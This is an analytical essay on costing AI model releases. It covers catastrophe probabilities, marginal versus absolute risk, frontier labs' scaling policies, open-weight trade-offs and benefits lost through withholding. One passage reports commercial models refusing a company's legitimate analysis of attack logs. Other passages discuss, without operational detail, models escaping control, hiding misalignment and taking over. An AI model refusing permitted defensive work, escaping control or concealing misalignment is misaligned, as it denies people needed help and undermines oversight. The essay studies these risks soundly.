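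Anthropic also states its conclusions in words. An analyst can't multiply "low" by "somewhat low" without choosing numbers for them, and two analysts may choose numbers that differ by a factor of 100. Still, the total risk can't be lower than its largest component. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total can't be "very low", as thezvi points out.

The unit of harm also needs to be converted into a change in the probability of catastrophe. In April, Anthropic gave the example of a harm that raises the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by at least 50 percent. If that likelihood is otherwise 2 percent, a 50 percent rise adds one percentage point. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing that rise therefore adds 0.001 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is the number to use in the decision tree.

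### Allowing for a flawed argument

A very low estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed how to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong, using the safety case for a particle collider as their main example. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X if A is sound) + P(not A) × P(X if A is flawed)

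Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a million. It has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a mistake.

If the argument's own estimate were ten times lower, at one in ten million, the total would fall only from 11 to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance that the argument is wrong would lower the total to 6 in a million. Once an estimate is very low, another reviewer may therefore be more useful than another safeguard.

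An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model of the situation leaves something out, or its calculation contains a mistake. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had done the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield.

The hardest input to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flaw doesn't make catastrophe certain, so the analyst should enter whatever probability would have seemed reasonable without the argument. For Anthropic's argument, the obvious case to calculate is that Claim 1 is false. In the earlier example, a 10 percent chance that the model can hide would raise the probability of severe pervasive misalignment from 0.26 to 0.7 percent.

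Anthropic has made this sort of correction in words. thezvi reports that Anthropic's claims supported a "very low" rating for the eight pathways, but that it settled on "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic gave the same explanation when it released Claude Fable 5.1, citing the recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was right to raise the rating, but without numbers nobody can tell whether it raised it enough.

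### Pricing events that have never happened

None of these methods can include a danger that nobody has listed. Anthropic's Claim 7, that its threat modelling is sufficient, is meant to cover this gap. thezvi doubts that it can, because preparing for eight named dangers teaches a company little about how it would cope with a ninth. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not even systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

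*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, contrasts frontier AI with a new medicine that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they only need to find out how often the medicine causes it. With frontier AI, someone has to imagine the harm before anyone can estimate how likely it is.

Terrorism insurance provides the precedent. For a US government programme, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Nothing like it had happened, but an insurer knows which buildings and workers it covers in the area and can work out what it would have to pay.

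*Dark Speculation* would make this a regular process. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters gives each one a probability and a range of losses. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the cycle repeats. Each round adds some events to the set that people have imagined, and they stay in that set unless they occur.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Zᵢ is the loss from each, the total loss is

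X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the basic version, catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, so the expected loss is that rate multiplied by the length of the period and the average loss per catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate this with an exponential distribution of losses, under which the probability of a loss more than ten times the average is about 0.005 percent. An exponential distribution would be a poor assumption for catastrophes whose losses have fat tails, and the paper then presents a more general family of models.

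Suppose the underwriters have priced three kinds of event:

| Kind of event | Yearly probability | Loss ($ billion) | Expected yearly loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.02% | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.005% | 20,000 | 1.0 |

The total expected loss is $1.5 billion a year, whereas an estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would be zero. If the writers then think of a fourth kind of catastrophe, with a 0.01 percent probability and a loss of $10 trillion, the total rises to $2.5 billion even though the world is no more dangerous than before. If they keep finding events as costly as the earlier ones in each round, the list is probably far from complete.

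The proposal to keep the two teams independent seems wise, since people who have spent weeks on a story tend to find it plausible. The proposal also calls for scenarios with detailed causes and countermeasures. Detail can correct excessive fear as well as complacency, because the writer has to say what else would have to go wrong. But a detailed scenario, such as a bombing on a particular corner at a particular hour, has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. The underwriters must therefore estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks, and the classes must not overlap if their probabilities are to be added.

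Underwriters are likely to estimate the losses from an AI catastrophe better than its probability. They know what buildings, hospital treatment and lost business cost, but they have no record of AI catastrophes, so they can't judge from experience how often one will occur. Their professional habits don't make up for the missing record.

### Which factors have data

An analyst should mark every factor with the kind of support it has, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a measurement.

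| Factor | What analysts can use | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Help that the model gives | Trials with and without it; benchmarks | Data, for the tasks in the trial |
| Failure of safeguards | Attack tests; operating records | Data, for weaknesses that someone has looked for |
| Frequency of known misbehaviour | Test runs; transcripts | Data, which may not carry over to normal use |
| Detection by monitors | Tests on known examples | Data, for misbehaviour that testers thought of |
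| Hostile groups and their attempts | Cases that someone detected | Some data on cybercrime; mostly judgement on mass killing |
| Success of an attack | Past attacks | Some data for hacking; judgement for biological weapons |
| Scale of harm | Past disasters; insurers' loss models | Data for smaller events; judgement for the largest |
| Harm from known misalignment | Expert argument | Judgement |
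| Unknown severe misalignment | Absence of warning signs | Judgement |
| Pathways that nobody has listed | Nothing | Neither |
| Risk if the main argument is wrong | Nothing direct | Neither |

More testing mostly improves the estimates in the first four rows. If trials settled two of four factors exactly but the other two could each be off by ten times, the product could still be off by 100 times. The analyst can record who gave each estimate in the judgement rows, its range and the reasons for it. Any single number in the last two rows would be arbitrary, so the analyst should try several and see whether the best option changes.

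## Measuring what one model adds to total risk

In the misuse example, the probability of catastrophe over two years was 0.038 percent with general hosted access and 0.020 percent if the developer withheld the model. With withholding as the baseline, the marginal contribution of hosted access was the difference between these total risks, 0.018 percentage points. This assumed that nobody else would offer attackers similar help in those two years.

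### What the baseline has to state

An analyst can replace that assumption by answering three questions:

- Which models do others already offer, and how easily can attackers get dangerous help from them?
- How soon will others match the new model?
- How would they react to its release, or to restraint?

On the first question, Tse and colleagues argue that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a capability in a closed model may not be accessible to attackers. In the misuse example, attackers get help from a hosted model with filters in 10 percent of attempts. If someone published the weights of an equally capable model, attackers would get help every time, and the probability of catastrophe would rise more than fivefold, from 0.038 to 0.20 percent.

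The second question concerns the replacement lag, the time until someone else offers the same thing. Suppose a developer could publish its model's weights now, and another company will publish an equally capable model some months later. After that, attackers could get help from the second model even if the first had never been released, so the first release adds risk only during the lag. The table uses the same two-year example and a catastrophe that costs $20 trillion.

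| Months until an equal open model appears | Total risk if the developer withholds | Total risk if it publishes | Marginal contribution (percentage points) | Added expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.155% | 0.20% | 0.045 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.09 | 18 |
| 24 or more | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.18 | 36 |

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year corresponds to the first two rows. This figure needs careful use because the lag in biology or hacking may differ from the lag in general ability, and companies may stop publishing weights as their models become more dangerous. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI already gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations. Releasing a model can also shorten the lag, since rivals may catch up sooner by studying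 it.

A baseline that moves with the market can also let small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose each new model adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk that earlier models created, and a regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.05. Ten releases in a row would pass, and together they would add 0.2 points. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and advise developers to review the trend periodically.

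One remedy is to also compare the model with the tools available at a fixed date. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI places a model in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical threats if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Later models can't make that test easier to pass. But a fixed baseline can't show what withholding one model today would change, so the decision still requires a baseline that is updated as new tools become available.

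### Why the contributions don't add up

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a terrorist group could use any one of them to carry out an attack. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent with the models and zero without them. If one company withdraws its model, the group uses another and the probability stays at 10 percent. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, although the five models together create all of it.

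Suppose instead that each of the five models has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent. With four models it is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4 percent, so each model adds 6.6 percentage points. The five contributions sum to 33 points, 8 fewer than the total.

The contributions can also sum to more than the total risk. If an attack needed two different models and had a 10 percent chance of success when both were available, withdrawing either would remove the whole risk. Each model would therefore contribute 10 percentage points, and the contributions would sum to 20.

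The two cases with five models roughly correspond to misuse and misalignment. An attacker whom one company turns away can try another, but a rival's dangerous model doesn't prevent a developer's own model from escaping. Independent risks barely overlap when their probabilities are small. If each of the five models had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, each would add 0.0996 percentage points to the total risk. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a much better argument about misuse than about misalignment.

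Even for misuse, a model's contribution is exactly zero only if at least one other company is certain to keep its model available. If there is a 10 percent chance that the other four companies will all withdraw their models, the fifth model's expected contribution is 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point. At a loss of $20 trillion, that adds $200 billion to the expected loss.

Some people think a company can do wrong even if it adds nothing to the total. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This explains why all five companies share responsibility for the attack, but it doesn't determine how much benefit one of them should give up when withdrawing its model would save no one.

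Another approach is to divide the total risk among the models. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method does this by imagining that the models arrive one at a time. A model's Shapley value is the average risk it adds over every possible order of arrival. In the terrorist example, the first model to arrive adds 10 points and the rest add nothing. Each model comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 2 points. In the escape example, the five arrivals add 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6 points, so each model gets the average, 8.2 points.

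| Measure (percentage points) | Any one model is enough for an attack | Each model may escape independently |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk from all five | 10 | 41 |
| Marginal contribution of each | 0 | 6.6 |
| Sum of marginal contributions | 0 | 33 |
| Shapley value of each | 2 | 8.2 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 10 | 41 |

Shapley values always sum to the total, so they are suitable for dividing the cost of insurance or a compensation fund. They are a poor guide to one company's choice. In the terrorist example, a Shapley value of 2 percentage points on a $20 trillion loss is an expected loss of $400 billion. A company that used this figure would withhold a model worth $50 billion, even though withholding it would not reduce the risk.

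A regulator who can bind all five companies should compare release by all of them with release by none. If each model brings $50 billion in benefits, release by all five is worth 250 − 0.10 × 20,000 = −$1,750 billion in the terrorist example. Yet each company, taking the others' releases as given, sees a gain of $50 billion and no added risk. A ban that binds only four of the five would leave the risk at 10 percent in that example, but would cut it from 41 to 10 percent in the escape example.

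A company can't choose for its rivals, so it should use its marginal contribution in the formula, meaning the risk its model adds to the total. It should also report its model's absolute risk and what would happen if every company acted as it does, because a company's marginal contribution can be near zero even when the joint outcome is very bad.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained the company's absolute pledge to "keep risks below acceptable levels." Anthropic removed the pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

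Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, requires a separate analysis of absolute and marginal risk. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards. It also undertakes to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what other developers' systems already pose. Further requirements apply if Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead. It must then explain:

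- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The board and the trust must also approve the report if the marginal argument plays "a major role," but the policy doesn't define "major." Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems." A baseline has to establish whether those risks are unavoidable, particularly when Anthropic's own releases may affect what its rivals do.

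The earlier policy already allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," and that the second extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The larger change is that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and will add stronger protections if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it planned for strong future protections and would weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

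Anthropic's main reason for dropping the requirement to pause alone is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the rules, gives two more reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). First, he felt enormous pressure under the old rules to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding otherwise would have required Anthropic to pause alone. Second, a company can be unable to show that a risk is low and still be far from able to convince the world that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show well enough that one of its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks most people would see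 a unilateral pause on such evidence as a false alarm, and some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risk, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They still prefer the new policy to keeping a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have honoured. They argue that invoking the old exception would have given the company an incentive to understate its marginal contribution to risk. The new policy doesn't remove that incentive, because a low estimate can still justify a release. Approval by the board and the trust helps only if their members can challenge the company's forecast of what its rivals will do.

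An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covers three situations, the first two of which concern models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.
- If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
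- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The first rule makes sense given the baseline, since a developer with no close rival causes nearly all the risk that its model poses. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the appendix has no rule for the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safety measures. Developers are also most tempted to use the marginal argument in that situation.

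Anthropic (2026) stated more clearly in its April update that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Rivals' reactions to its November pause on general releases could provide some of the evidence that baselines now lack, although nobody can observe what rivals would have done without the pause.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a narrower rule. It applies when another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. After rigorously confirming that this has happened, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

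- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must announce it publicly;
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to changes in the frontier landscape. Fortune reported that the clause was one of the main points of criticism when the framework came out.

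The rule has a clear advantage over Anthropic's approach because it depends on a release that has already happened and that outsiders can check, whereas Anthropic's analysis may also consider future models. But the rule's first condition tests marginal contribution, so it has the same problem as the example of the five companies. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80 percent. If attackers use the rival's model, OpenAI could weaken its filters to 85 percent without changing total risk, and it would still be more protective than the rival. If the rival later repaired its filters, attackers would turn to OpenAI's model, which would now let through 15 percent of dangerous requests instead of 1 percent. An analyst should therefore count the protection that strong safeguards would provide if the baseline changed, even while a model with weaker safeguards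 is available.

Even without this clause, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, by contrast, states an absolute rule. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it.

### Effects on other developers

A release can also change how dangerous other companies' models are. It may make rivals hurry, reveal methods they can copy, set a standard they feel obliged to meet, or earn money for safety research. These effects can be larger than the model's own risk, and if they reduce risk on balance, the release can lower total risk.

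In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that by starting a "Race to the Top," Anthropic can make total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

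Some outside evidence suggests that practices spread. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. The count doesn't measure how much the frameworks reduced risk, and weaker practices may spread in the same way.

In an invented example, a hosted model directly adds 0.018 percentage points to total risk, and four rivals each pose a separate risk of 0.1 percent. Competition from the release leads each rival to cut some testing, but each rival also adopts a safeguard that the release demonstrates.

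| Effect | Change in total risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own contribution | +0.018 |
| Four rivals hurry, adding 0.02 each | +0.080 |
| Four rivals copy the safeguard, removing 0.03 each | −0.120 |
| Total | −0.022 |

Here the release slightly reduces total risk. If the safeguard were only half as effective, the release would add 0.038 points in total, about twice the model's own contribution. Nobody has measured either reaction for a real release, so the analyst should list these effects separately and test whether the decision depends on them. A developer that reports only one net figure can make almost any release look safe.

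The analyst also has to distinguish two baselines. Amodei compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it, but the baseline for a release decision is the same company withholding one model. A company could lower total risk over its lifetime and still raise it with a particular release. If the company can publish a new safeguard without releasing the model, the benefit of rivals copying that safeguard doesn't count in favour of release.

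### Could publishing a dangerous model save lives?

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt guesses that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody published such weights and closed models had good safeguards against this misuse.

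Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a severe pandemic. Greenblatt puts the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest of the estimate must come from a larger increase or from worse pandemics. According to a reader's comment on the post, pandemics will cause about 2.4 million expected deaths a year if they kill as large a share of people as they did on average between 1900 and 2023. Another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4 percent.

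If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the yearly loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights would bring that much more economic benefit than offering the same model through a controlled service. The release would be a mistake on these grounds alone.

But Greenblatt also estimates that there is a roughly 30 percent chance that AI systems will take over, and that takeover and other causes will kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity in expectation. Open weights could reduce these dangers by letting outside researchers study and modify powerful models and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths that releasing weights would cause at this level of capability.

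A break-even calculation shows why. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To save 100,000 lives, a year of open access would have to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000. Someone who expected later AI systems to kill 1.6 million people would need a reduction of more than 6 percent to reach the same conclusion. The result therefore depends mostly on how large the reader thinks the later danger is and on whether open weights reduce it. Open weights might increase the danger by helping more people advance AI capabilities, or they might slow progress by cutting the largest companies' profits.

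Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, which would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. Greenblatt would regard one as an aggressive act unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. But Greenblatt also doesn't think people worried about AI takeover should campaign against them, because opposing early releases to set a precedent seems to have large downsides and a doubtful benefit.

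The 100,000 deaths are the effect of anyone publishing such models compared with nobody doing so, not the marginal effect of each model. If another company would publish an equivalent model six months later, one release would add about 50,000 expected deaths and half a year of open research, instead of 100,000 deaths and a full year.

Greenblatt expects publishing a model's weights to start doing more harm than good once models can spread and sustain themselves without human help, or speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. Releases that reveal important methods unknown to rivals would also be harmful, though AI companies leak so much that this may matter less. METR found that AI help has nearly doubled the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models. This is not the same measure as the pace of algorithmic improvement, but by Greenblatt's criterion,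 publishing the weights of a model at today's frontier would probably do more harm than good. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

Greenblatt also notes that open weights would bring much less benefit if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. An analyst who compares only open weights and ordinary hosted access would miss this third option, which could provide much of the research benefit while keeping the weights away from terrorists.

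## Estimating the benefits lost by withholding or delay

The benefit lost by withholding a model is the benefit it would provide beyond the best model still available, for as long as no other model matches it. If rivals will soon match the model, this loss is small, and withholding the model also prevents little misuse.

### The gain over the next best model

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies this idea to single problems. It measures the expected cost of getting a correct answer, and counts a new model's gain as the amount it saves over the cheapest existing option, including human experts. Suppose a correct answer costs $30 from an expert, $2 from the cheapest existing model and $1.50 from the new model. The new model's gain is 50 cents, although AI as a whole saves $28.50 compared with the expert.

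For a whole society, a rough version is

forgone benefit = yearly value of AI × extra usefulness of the new model × years until others match it

Generative AI is worth $183 billion a year to American users, according to the latest estimate. If a new model is 10 percent more useful than its best rival, and the rival catches up after six months, the forgone benefit is $183 billion × 0.10 × 0.5, or about $9 billion, which is 5 percent of the yearly total. Six months is a realistic lag. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute hacking tests in which leading open-weight models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

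Even the $9 billion estimate assumes that everyone would switch to the better model and gain from it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business use of AI through two large marketplaces. Programmers relied on models near the frontier, but weaker models dominated translation and role-play. For many uses, the best model's extra ability did not seem to justify its price. If only a third of AI's value comes from work that needs the better model, the forgone benefit falls to $3 billion.

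If a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, a benefit of $183 billion would justify raising its probability by up to 0.9 percentage points, while a benefit of $9 billion would justify an increase of less than 0.05 percentage points.

A regulator that delays every developer at once can't reduce its estimate of the lost benefits in the same way, because no other developer can release a comparable model in the meantime. The loss then lasts as long as the delay, and later generations of models may arrive late too.

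### What users would lose

Most people pay little or nothing for AI, so economists estimate its value by asking how much money users would accept to give it up. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered each American user they surveyed a random sum between $1 and $500 to go without all AI tools for a month. In March 2026, the average user would have needed $124.50 to do so, which comes to $172 billion for 115 million users over 12 months. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page of the same name put the total at $183 billion in July, 58 percent more than a year earlier.

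The typical user would have given up AI for about $11. The average is much higher because some users value it very highly, and about 12 percent refused even $500. If each of them is counted at $500, the survey's upper limit, they contribute 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the average, almost half of it.

This is a good estimate of what AI as a whole is worth to users, apart from the usual doubt about whether people would act as they answer. It is a poor guide to the value of any one model, because the offer required people to give up every tool at once. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude showed no significant difference in how much they valued AI, which suggests that most of them could switch without losing much. Between March and July 2026 the value per user fell slightly, so the total rose only because more people used AI. Many of the new users would presumably have started even if only the older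 models had been available.

### Revenue and investment are not benefits

The benefit lost by withholding or delaying a model is what its users and developer would have gained, not the developer's revenue, though revenue is easy to measure. Suppose a subscriber values a service at $100 a month, pays $20, and costs the developer $12 to serve. The subscriber gains $80 and the developer $8, so society gains $88. Adding the $20 payment to the $100 would count it twice.

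Revenue is usually far smaller than the benefit to users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from these AI tools at about $14 billion for 2025. They cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators captured only about 3 percent of the gains from major technologies in the late twentieth century. But a new model's revenue can be far larger than the benefit it adds. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took demand from earlier Sonnet models. All of those sales would count as revenue for the new model, though customers gained only the difference between the two versions.

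Investment is also a misleading measure of AI's benefits, because building data centres is a cost and the benefits come from what people later do with AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that data-centre construction and rising share prices have together raised US GDP by about 0.6 percent. Most of that is extra demand, which in an economy already at full employment partly crowds out other spending, such as housing.

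### Productivity, and how far forecasts differ

Businesses gain when AI helps their staff produce more. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and that the recent rise in productivity mostly predates the spread of generative AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of a gain in the revised figures of March 2026. Either way, nobody can isolate one model's contribution from national statistics.

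Forecasts of AI's effect on yearly productivity growth over the next few years differ widely. Slides by the economist Avinash Collis list estimates from 0.07 percentage points, by Daron Acemoglu, to 1.5 points, by Goldman Sachs. Better formulas won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu's paper and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula but reach very different results because their assumptions differ.

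*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much larger US GDP would be in 2030 with AI than without it in three scenarios. It does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The last two columns below assume a $30 trillion economy and a model that increases AI's contribution to GDP by a tenth for six months.

| Scenario | Gain in GDP from AI | Yearly gain ($ billion) | One model's share ($ billion) |
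|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% | 480 | 24 |
| Substantial change | 8.3% | 2,490 | 125 |
| Extreme change | 32% | 9,600 | 480 |

If releasing the model adds an expected loss of $60 billion, as in the first decision tree at a 0.3 percent probability of catastrophe, the developer should withhold it in the first scenario and release it in the other two. Changing the growth forecast can therefore change the decision as easily as changing the risk estimate can.

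All three shares are probably too high, because businesses adopt new tools slowly and a six-month lead may end before most have changed how they work. The gains also come with unemployment, which in the extreme scenario reaches nearly one in five cognitive workers, such as managers and office staff, by 2030. An analyst who adds productivity to users' surplus should subtract the overlap, since almost half of the people Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed use AI for work.

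### Science, security and safety research

A scientific result can be worth more than all the everyday uses of a model, but it is much harder to predict. Carollo and colleagues give as examples the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and AlphaFold, which researchers use to study proteins. Developers tend to report usage rather than results. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that more than 10,000 scientists had used its scientific connectors within 28 days, which is evidence of demand but not of what they discovered.

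Medical benefits need particular care because they can dominate the total. Researchers can also search for treatments with existing models, so the loss from withholding a new model depends on how much sooner it would lead to a treatment. Suppose a developer argues that its model will lead to a treatment that saves 20,000 people a year, so withholding it for six months would result in 10,000 deaths. At the US health department's $14.1 million per statistical life, that is a loss of $141 billion. But if the new model would bring the treatment forward by only one month, and the search has a 20 percent chance of success, the expected loss is 20,000 ÷ 12 × 0.2 = 333 lives, or $4.7 billion.

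For security, the benefit depends on who lacks an alternative. Commey treats the capability that a release adds to a group as the usefulness of the model to that group, multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still have no adequate substitute. If substitutes arrive at random at a constant average rate λ per year, the added capability after *t* years is

q × e^(−λt)

where *q* is usefulness. Suppose small hospitals would wait two years on average for a substitute (λ = 0.5) and a skilled hacking group six months (λ = 2). After one year, a release adds 0.61*q* to the hospitals' capability but only 0.14*q* to the hackers'. Withholding would mostly have delayed the defenders. The result reverses if the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. Unskilled attackers, who have few other routes to such a model, gain nearly the full *q*.

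Defenders may be unable to use strong AI models even when those models are on sale, as Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in shows. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the company completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

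Giving everyone a better model may improve security only a little. *The Oracle's Gambit* compares successive models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, using inputs from a simulated panel of language models. When attackers and defenders both had the newest model, defenders ended up only slightly better off, and attacks became more frequent. Defenders gained more when they had a better model than attackers did. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until someone writes a repair and they install it. By July 2026, Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, had begun sorting reports, but the White House announcement gave no figures for repairs.

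Safety research sometimes needs the strongest models, because weaker ones may not show the behaviour researchers want to study. Its main benefit is a lower probability of later catastrophe, so that benefit belongs in the *p* terms of the general formula and shouldn't be counted again under B. If a catastrophe would cause a $20 trillion loss and six months of research would cut its probability by 0.001 percentage points, the research is worth $200 million.

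### Delay and permanent loss

Delaying a model's release loses much less of some benefits than never releasing it would, but almost as much of others. The figures in the table are based on a 3 percent discount rate and the assumption that nobody else would offer an equal model.

| Benefit | Cost of a six-month delay | Cost of never releasing |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or design worth $10 billion once | $0.15 billion | $10 billion |
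| A service worth an extra $10 billion a year | $5 billion | $10 billion every year |
| A treatment that saves 20,000 people a year | 10,000 lives | 20,000 lives every year |
| A repair that would stop an attack in month four | All the harm from that attack | The same harm, and perhaps further attacks |

A proof is just as true if it arrives six months later, but a delayed treatment can't bring back the people who died waiting for it, and a delayed repair can't undo an attack it would have prevented. An analyst should therefore list the deaths and attacks expected during the delay separately, instead of reducing the total benefit by a few percent.

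If another company will match the model in six months, delaying release by six months loses the model's whole advantage, just as withholding it permanently would.

### Which benefits survive restricted access

How much benefit is lost by limiting a model to vetted users depends on whether other people can benefit without using it themselves. Published proofs reach everyone, and the maintainers of a widely used program can protect millions of people with one repair. But a chatbot's 115 million users benefit by using it themselves, so giving access to only 100 organisations would lose almost all of that benefit. Even the 12 percent who valued AI most highly amount to about 14 million people, far too many to vet one by one.

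In this invented example, a model would bring $39 billion of benefits over six months of general access.

| Benefit | General access ($ billion) | Share that 100 vetted organisations capture | Vetted access ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' surplus | 9 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Business productivity | 12 | 25% | 3.0 |
| Science and medicine | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Software repairs | 10 | 70% | 7.0 |
| Total | 39 | 45% | 17.4 |

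The earlier decision tree assumed that vetted access keeps 90 percent of the benefit, or $45 billion out of $50 billion. At 45 percent, it would keep $22.5 billion. With a 0.1 percent probability of catastrophe under full release, vetted access would then be worth 22.5 − 4 = $18.5 billion and full release $30 billion, which reverses the ranking. Using a single percentage for "benefits kept" is therefore risky unless the analyst builds it up from its parts.

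### Why estimates run too high or too low

A developer that wants to release a model can overstate the model's worth without saying anything false, by describing the good the company does instead of what the model adds. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep it able to do beneficial work, such as offering discounts to nonprofits, publishing safety methods and advising policymakers. Anthropic could have continued much of this work for some time with the models it already had, so little of it counts as a benefit of any particular release.

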